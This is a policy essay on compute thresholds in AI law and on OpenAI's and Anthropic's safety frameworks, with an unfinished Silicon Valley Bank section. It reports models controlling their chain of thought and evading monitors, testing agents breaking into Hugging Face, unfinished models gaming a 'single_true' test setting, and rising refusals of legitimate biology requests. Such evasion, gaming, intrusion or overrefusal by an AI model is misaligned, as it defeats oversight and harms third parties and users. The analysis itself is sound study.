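Under the EU's AI Act as it stood in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents and keep the model secure. Commission guidance lists four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

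American lawmakers chose a threshold ten times higher. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models above 10²⁶ operations that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it and questioned whether a law should be based on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

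California's later law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold but places more duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue test. Cheaper chips don't raise a company's revenue above that threshold, so the test limits how many companies have the heaviest duties. It also exempts a well-funded startup from those duties if it trains an enormous model before it has many customers.

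### Why the count speeds up

The largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a tenth the size of the largest run 18 months from now, and about a hundredth the size of the largest run in three years.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models fit this rate. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in just under two years. If the trend has continued, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 use about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 700 times the EU's threshold.

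The number of models above the threshold grows quickly because developers train few models near the frontier and many more below it. Suppose every year they release 15 models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run, 25 trained with 10 to 100 times less than that run, and 60 trained with 100 to 1,000 times less.

| | Fixed line's distance below the largest run | New models a year above the fixed line | New models a year above a line kept at a tenth of the largest run |
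|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 times | 15 | 15 |
| After 18 months | 100 times | 40 | 15 |
| After three years | 1,000 times | 100 | 15 |

Developers release no more models in the third year than in the first, but the fixed threshold catches almost seven times as many. Older models also stay in the tier while they are on the market, so the total grows even faster.

### How many models will cross it?

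Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computation developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of earlier years. About 30 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP when they wrote in April 2025. They expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more models crossing each threshold every year. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

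Epoch AI's own list has 33 models above 10²⁵, but the newest date from mid-2025, so the list confirms the forecast's starting point but can't be used to test its predictions. Even that count is uncertain, because Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and couldn't rule out another 22 models. When a company publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often infers the computation from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When it tried this on Qwen-2.5 72B, it got 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold, although the real figure of 7.9 × 10²⁴ is below it.

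Epoch AI also forecast how many "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, would exceed 10²⁶. It expected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 in its cautious scenario to 528 in its most aggressive one. If the forecast is right, the higher threshold will catch roughly as many models in early 2027 as the lower one did 18 months earlier, which is what tenfold growth every 18 months would produce.

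A threshold set relative to the largest training run might not catch a steady number of models. Epoch AI expects 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56. Such a threshold keeps the tier small only if few companies can afford training runs close to the largest.

Kumar and Manning caution that a model above the threshold isn't necessarily regulated. A Chinese company may never offer its model in Europe, for example. The count also depends on what the law treats as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because it counts only new training runs, and DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. In 2025 the AI Office proposed that a company modifying someone else's model should count as the provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Pinsent Masons reported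 that the office knew of no modification that large at the time. A fixed threshold for modifications would catch more of them as computing gets cheaper, just as the main threshold catches more models.

### Is a growing tier an overinclusive one?

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute in 2023, because training methods improve. If models trained with that much compute were dangerous in 2023, they still are, and a tier with 300 of them is large because there are 300 dangerous models.

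The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model stops meeting the definition as others overtake it. But the threshold for presuming that a model has these capabilities stays at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. Each year it covers more models that don't meet the definition, so the tier is becoming overinclusive by the Act's own standard.

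There is a good case for concentrating on the newest models, because they can do things nobody has studied, while millions of people have used the older ones for years. A threshold that rises with the largest training run helps regulators find unknown dangers, but it is a poor way to keep known ones covered. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run at the time, and the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the threshold were always a tenth of the largest run, it would stop covering new models of that size 18 months later, although the virus would be just as deadly. Capability thresholds are meant to avoid this problem because they are defined by the dangerous ability itself.

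### Capable models below the line

Better methods also let developers build capable models without exceeding the threshold. If these methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 5.6 × 10²⁴. The newer model would fall outside the EU's tier despite having the same abilities.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that can have this effect:

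- Fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data, can improve a model noticeably once it uses about 15% of the original computation.
- Reusing a model, for instance by training a new one on an older one's answers, can save up to nine tenths of the computation.
- Expanding a small trained model into a larger one can save 20% to 76%.
- Letting a model do more computation each time someone uses it can replace some of its training.

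By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer usually lets a developer match a model's performance with about 100 times less training computation. A developer could therefore train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and get results that would otherwise take 10²⁶. But an answer that normally costs one cent would then cost between $1 and $10. That would be too expensive for a company answering routine questions from millions of customers, but it would hardly matter to someone who wanted to carry out a single attack on a power station's software.

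OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are models of this kind already on the market. They use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, and Epoch AI thinks both are probably below 10²⁵ because they are small. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's line, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them imposes any duty based on computation at the time of use.

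### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this a central objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that many improvements to models add nothing to the training total and so don't count towards the threshold. The relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a legislature that picks a number is claiming to know which abilities will appear at which size. Hooker considered the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail.

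In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that computation is an imperfect measure of risk, but defended it as an initial filter. They argued that crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and then to tests, which should determine what safeguards the model needs. They thought no other measure was as easy to obtain early and to check from outside. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time.

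Their defence works well against overinclusion. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, testing will show that it is harmless, and the only loss is the unnecessary testing. The defence works less well against underinclusion, where Hooker's objection is strongest, because a dangerous model that stays below the threshold is never tested.

The AI Act partly covers this gap. The Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold to the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But it has to notice the model first, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold has to show that it doesn't belong in the tier. The Commission seems to share some of Hooker's doubts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* reports that the Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, calls training computation the most suitable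 measure for now, but an imperfect one that it may replace.

### Arguing a model out, or moving the line

A provider has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it has. It can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. This argument has to be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For a model at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company might show that the model does far worse than the leading models on tests of programming, biology and long-term planning. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the tier.

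This argument gets easier to make every year because the comparison is with the most advanced models. The word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such cases. If the 2028 forecast is right, most models in the tier could be well behind the frontier and have a plausible claim to leave the tier. Reviewing those claims individually would take up the attention the exemption is meant to save.

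Outsiders can't easily tell whether any provider has succeeded, because providers send their arguments to the AI Office and the only public sign of success would be a model's absence from the Commission's list.

Changing the threshold would deal with all these models at once. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. It had not done so by July 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

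The Act doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms, which it mentions as a reason for a change, make smaller models more dangerous and so favor a lower threshold, while the growth of the largest training runs favors a higher one. Raising it to 10²⁶ would delay the problem by only about 18 months. Kumar and Manning forecast that at least 45 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, more than the 33 that Epoch AI found above the current threshold.

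Tying the threshold to the largest training run would avoid repeated amendments, but it would require knowing how large that run was. Epoch AI had too little information to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company planning a model would also have to guess whether a rival's next run would raise the threshold above the compute it planned to use.

### How many reviewers for each model?

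The AI Office's unit for the most advanced models has 36 people, about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If the unit stayed the same size and the 2028 forecast proved right, each person would have between three and nine models. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would leave more than two people for each new model.

The AI Office's safety and compliance units have 71 people together, and the office is expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Even if all 111 worked on these models, which is unlikely because the compliance unit has other duties, each person would have one to three models by the end of 2028. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources didn't match its future tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe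 gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

These ratios probably exaggerate the dilution. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, so an official who has read a company's safety policy can use that knowledge for several models. Many older models will also have few users left by 2028. Most importantly, the office doesn't have to choose models at random, because companies usually announce new frontier models, whereas finding dangerous recruitment software among thousands of products takes complaints or luck.

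The office's first months of enforcement suggest that it does choose. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

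Gaining access to the models has been harder than identifying them. The Next Web reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some, including Anthropic's Mythos. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to develop ways to check claims about computation. A provider that used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declared 9 × 10²⁴ would stay out of the tier, and an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two wouldn't show that the declaration was false.

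## What does a lab's danger level mean once every new model reaches it?

A company that sets its thresholds by what a model can do, rather than by the computation used to train it, won't put a model in a strict tier merely because it is large, but all its new models can still end up in the same tier. This happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when it gave all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, the same danger level in two areas.

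### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. It covers only "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

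| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
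| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI tests a model during development and before release. It compares the scores with "indicative" thresholds, such as the score of an expert who outperforms 80% of other experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. The level is therefore a judgement that draws on test scores, and a model can be above some thresholds and below others.

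In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI can't release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that block dangerous answers, and protecting the model from theft. For self-improvement, a High rating requires only better security.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't worked out those safeguards, so the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out this gap and argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the framework mostly left open how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

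The High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A model that gives a novice no more help than rival chatbots already do can still be High, because those chatbots didn't exist in 2021. This baseline is sensible if the aim is to limit the total danger from AI, but it also makes it very likely that every capable model will eventually be High.

### From precaution to routine

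OpenAI first treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5-thinking a month later. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High as a precaution.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. By July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fast, small Luna were all High in both areas, but none was High in self-improvement.

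| Released | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, as a precaution |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, as a precaution | Critical |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High | High |

A precautionary label is bound to include some models that don't meet the definition. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points of dangerous ability with each release, and real danger starts at 70. The tests are imprecise, so the company can rule out danger only for models that score below 55. If five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the company puts the last three in the tier as a precaution, and only the one that scored 60 doesn't belong there. While abilities keep rising, the company is mostly applying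 the label one release early. The error would last longer if progress stopped at 60, or if the company kept selling small models at that level.

The biology results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to rule out that a model has reached a danger level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether a model can solve practical laboratory problems. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, which could hide their abilities, so it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct.

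| Test | Threshold for High | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 34.9% |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 38.6% |

On the third test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16. It passed the threshold only because OpenAI counted those 16 as correct. Counting refusals this way is cautious, but it means training a model to refuse more can make it look more dangerous. OpenAI attributes most of the jump in Astra's adjusted scores to its safety training rather than greater ability.

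Astra still passed two of the tests without any adjustment, and so did Luna, the cheapest model in the family. The 36 virologists who took the first test averaged 22%, less than half of Luna's score. A label that covers every new model may be correct, because even the small ones can now answer questions that few experts can. But a model that answers written questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a virus in a laboratory. OpenAI was still treating Astra as High "precautionarily" 14 months after it first used the label, and it expected that laboratory studies with real people might lead it to change that classification.

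### The first Critical model

The cybersecurity evidence for Astra was much stronger. OpenAI stopped using two of its tests for High because its models had become too good for the tests to measure anything. It relied instead on harder tests and on attempts to break into real software.

In one attempt, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find a way to break into it. They supervised the work for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so they asked for an attack on the official version, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

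Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks worked on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts described two such targets, while Irregular found none. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that Astra fell short, but OpenAI applied it anyway. That counts against the idea that labs will always interpret a strict tier's definition to exclude their own models, although the label also advertises a powerful model.

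### What did Critical change?

OpenAI had already slowed down before it considered Astra Critical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems.

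OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later.

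OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted who could use them and required new versions to pass behavioural tests before staff could work with them. Inside the company, automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

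It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. The company continued some work on Astra under stricter controls and paused the rest. That fits the rule if those controls counted as the missing Critical standard. But OpenAI had published only a description of what it did for Astra, not a general standard for Critical models, so outsiders could not compare the two. The rule also applies only once a model has reached Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have.

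OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Such a rule would apply whatever level the model had reached.

The new monitoring also has a weakness that grows as models become more capable. It relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. When OpenAI told models to control what they wrote there, for example by alternating capital and small letters, Astra managed it in 61% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts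 about the release, and also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally tied each capability threshold to a numbered AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards the company had to have in place once a model crossed the threshold. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

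In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't determined that it had. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. The safeguards included classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2, as did the small Claude Haiku 4.5 that October. Anthropic's levels then still separated its strongest models from its weaker ones.

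By February 2026, Anthropic had found that thresholds didn't work as it had hoped. In revising its policy, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model is close to a threshold but nobody can establish whether the model has crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, with unclear results. Such trials take so long that the company usually has a stronger model by the time they end.

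The revision also dropped the policy's central promise to stop training more capable models if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

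Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Crossing a clear threshold does set off an alarm, even if the threshold is slightly too high or too low.

### Expected or observed?

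Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up.

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered this acceleration, but METR reviewed it and concluded that it understated how much faster progress had become. In a separate assessment on 5 November, METR, with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

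Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy treats observed and expected speed-ups alike, so the threshold applies to both in the same way. The difference affects what outsiders can learn, because an evaluator can check an observed speed-up against records, while an expected one depends on the company's plans and on models that don't exist yet. A company that relies on expectations can act earlier, which is the point of a precaution, but it can also choose when to act.

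METR's own evidence is hard to check too. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, since a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would help any rival. But readers must now choose between two conclusions without seeing the facts that would best help them decide.

The two companies' labels can't be compared directly either. In the autumn when Anthropic declared its research threshold met, OpenAI still placed GPT-6 Sol and Luna below High in self-improvement. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days, which was also below OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI defines its threshold by how useful a model is as an assistant, while Anthropic defines its own by the pace of research, so both companies could be right.

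### Does the label still tell models apart?

OpenAI's High rating no longer distinguishes its new models from one another in biology or cybersecurity. A customer who learns that a GPT-6 model is rated High in both areas can conclude only that it isn't Astra.

The level still separates new models from old ones, and the small gap between Sol and Luna may not matter much if both can help a novice. Company staff also have the test scores, which carry far more information than the level. For example, OpenAI didn't run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

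OpenAI has also started using its own models as a finer scale. It requires its new monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model "of Sol capability or higher". This threshold divides the High tier, since Luna is also High but falls below it. OpenAI's engineers know what Sol can do, but outsiders can't easily apply the threshold to another company's model, and it has no fixed definition that a critic could hold OpenAI to.

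OpenAI increasingly sorts users as well as models. By default, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests to build a proof that a software flaw can be exploited. It completes 92% for security professionals whom OpenAI has checked and admitted to a programme called Daybreak Blue. When every model is dangerous if misused, knowing who the user is may be more useful than knowing which model they are using. Sorting users depends on OpenAI keeping impostors out, and an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the same access.

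For now, Critical sets Astra apart from GPT-6 Sol and Luna. But only five months passed between OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity and a family in which even the cheapest model was High. If cheap models catch up with Astra as quickly, Critical will also stop distinguishing new models from one another, and the April 2025 framework has no higher level.

### Did the safeguards get weaker?

OpenAI's published results show stronger protection in its newer models, although putting every model in the top tier should have left less for each one if attention were fixed. In one set of severe biology requests, each written to trick a model into helping, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10%, GPT-6 Sol 81% and Astra 98%. The comparison favours the new models because OpenAI built the test from tricks aimed at earlier ones. But half of the requests came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in training,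 so the new models hadn't simply memorised the answers.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological risks, found a smaller improvement. It reported that Astra with its safeguards refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra would also turn away about 47 of every 1,000 legitimate biology requests, compared with 10 for the older model, so the wide tier makes it harder for biologists to get help with ordinary experiments.

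Dilution is less of a danger here than at a regulator with a fixed staff, because software does most of the checking. If OpenAI doubles the amount of work it monitors, it can buy twice the computing power. Adding people to respond to alerts is harder. When OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, its monitors flagged 42 for more serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 830 such flags, and someone has to decide which of them should page staff, though most wouldn't.

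OpenAI limited this problem by varying the safeguards within the tier, describing them as "adapted to each model's capability profile" (OpenAI). Among the GPT-5.6 models, it gave Sol and Terra detectors that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt a dangerous answer. It also reserved the most sensitive abilities for trusted users. The High label therefore set minimum safeguards for every model, and the stronger models got more.

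A weakness of standard safeguards is that they can stay the same when a model changes within its danger level. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards it had designed for their GPT-5.6 counterparts because their levels hadn't changed. But GPT-6 Sol could control its chain of thought in 23% of medium-length cases, up from 16% for its predecessor. A change of that size makes monitoring slightly less reliable without moving the model to a new level. OpenAI did test for this change, even though the level stayed the same.

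The companies have loosened their promises while strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Both companies cited competition, so the number of models in the top tier doesn't fully explain either change. But a promise to stop at a threshold is much harder to keep once every new model reaches it.

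### Did effort move to definitions?

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex came close to the argument that critics of tiers predict. OpenAI listed safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In the next column, it described the danger of such a model escaping control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan unaided.

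The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards. It argued that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to a February 2026 Fortune report, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed this one lacked, and that it would clarify the wording. The text gives some support to both readings. They disagreed about what a table meant, and settling that wouldn't have shown whether the model was safe to use.

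Companies also put a lot of work into determining a model's danger level. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biology and introduced three new ones. It asked 14 outside experts where to set the new thresholds and admitted that setting them was difficult. In one of the retired tests, models had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out that there was only one right answer from a setting in the test software with "single_true" in its name.

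Some of this effort goes beyond paperwork and improves safety, though. Testing whether Astra was Critical uncovered previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, which OpenAI reported to their maintainers. Four private companies also spent the testing period trying to get past Astra's safeguards. They found no trick serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated search found some that worked, and OpenAI added further protections in response.

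Precaution also avoids some arguments. When OpenAI treats a model as High without proof, its staff can work on safeguards instead of having to agree on whether the model could help a novice. Unlike a provider using the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter, a company that has already built the safeguards for one High model has little to gain from arguing that the next belongs outside the tier.

Most of the arguments are therefore now about the next threshold, where the safeguards are new and expensive. OpenAI and Irregular tested Astra against different targets and got different results on the hardest ones. Anthropic and METR disagreed over how fast research was speeding up. Both questions concern real dangers, so the effort isn't wasted. But the companies still choose the tests, hold most of the evidence and make the final classification.

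## What goes wrong when the top tier is too narrow?

OpenAI rated several models High without proof that they could help anyone make a weapon. That makes sense if wrongly clearing a model could kill many people, while wrongly restricting one mostly costs money and turns away some honest biologists. The same imbalance is the best argument for a wide tier in law. Metal-on-metal hips, for example, reached American patients through 510(k) clearance instead of the strictest check, and harmed some of them.

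### When is a system worth including?

A system belongs in a tier if the harm its duties can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of compliance plus the value of what the regulator would otherwise do with its time:

*p* × *H* × *e* > *C* + *t* × *v*

Here *p* is the chance that the system causes serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *e* is the share of that harm the duties prevent. *C* is the company's compliance cost, *t* is the number of hours the regulator spends on the system, and *v* is the harm an hour of the regulator's work prevents elsewhere. The last term is the loss from dilution.

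Suppose a legislature is considering a common kind of software that decides which online shoppers get refunds and a rare kind that controls the chemicals in a city's drinking water. All figures here are invented, including the value of €500 for an hour of the regulator's time.

| Per system | Refund program | Water program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | 20% | 0.1% |
| Size of the harm | €100,000 | €500 million |
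| Share the duties prevent | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm prevented | €10,000 | €250,000 |
| Compliance cost | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Regulator's time | 20 hours (€10,000) | 100 hours (€50,000) |
| Total cost | €30,000 | €70,000 |
| Include it? | No | Yes |

The water program belongs in the tier even though 999 out of 1,000 such programs will never poison anyone. A critic could examine hundreds of them, find nothing wrong and call the category a waste of money. The refund program stays out even though it is 200 times more likely to cause harm. If companies sell 5,000 refund programs, including them would also take 100,000 hours of the regulator's time. The regulator would have to give up increasingly valuable work to free up those hours, so *v* would rise.

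The result depends heavily on how well the duties work. If they prevented only 10% of the harm, they would save an expected €50,000 per water program, less than the €70,000 they cost, so even the water program would not belong in the tier. The case for a wide tier is therefore also weaker if compliance becomes box-ticking.

Uncertainty about harm can justify a wider tier. Suppose legislators still think a faulty refund program would probably do €100,000 of harm, but see a 5% chance that the figure is €5 million, because some shops might also use the program to decide who can buy on credit. The average harm is then €345,000 (95% × €100,000 + 5% × €5 million). The duties would prevent an expected €34,500 of that harm, more than the €30,000 they cost. The refund program therefore now belongs in the tier, even though the legislators' best guess is still €100,000.

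This happens only when the bad surprises could be much larger than the good ones. If the harm were equally likely to be €50,000 or €150,000, the average would stay at €100,000 and the program would stay out. Harm is often lopsided because it can't fall below zero but can be far worse than anyone expected. Compliance duties can also do more damage than expected. For example, they might keep a useful medical program off the market, and patients would go without its help. Legislators who consider only the uncertain harms from programs will make the tier too wide.

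Putting a borderline system in the top tier also gives the regulator information about it, because its provider has to test it and report incidents. The regulator can then take the system out of the tier if it proves harmless. But the FDA moved device types out of its strictest class on its own initiative only about once every three years, so legislators shouldn't count on quick corrections.

### Silicon Valley Bank

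Congress narrowed the top tier of American bank regulation in 2018. After the 2008 financial crisis, it had required stricter rules for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion. It exempted banks with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the rules to apply to those between $100 billion and $250 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*.

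Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology and life science companies. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but was still below the new general threshold, with about $212 billion in assets, when the bank failed in March 2023.

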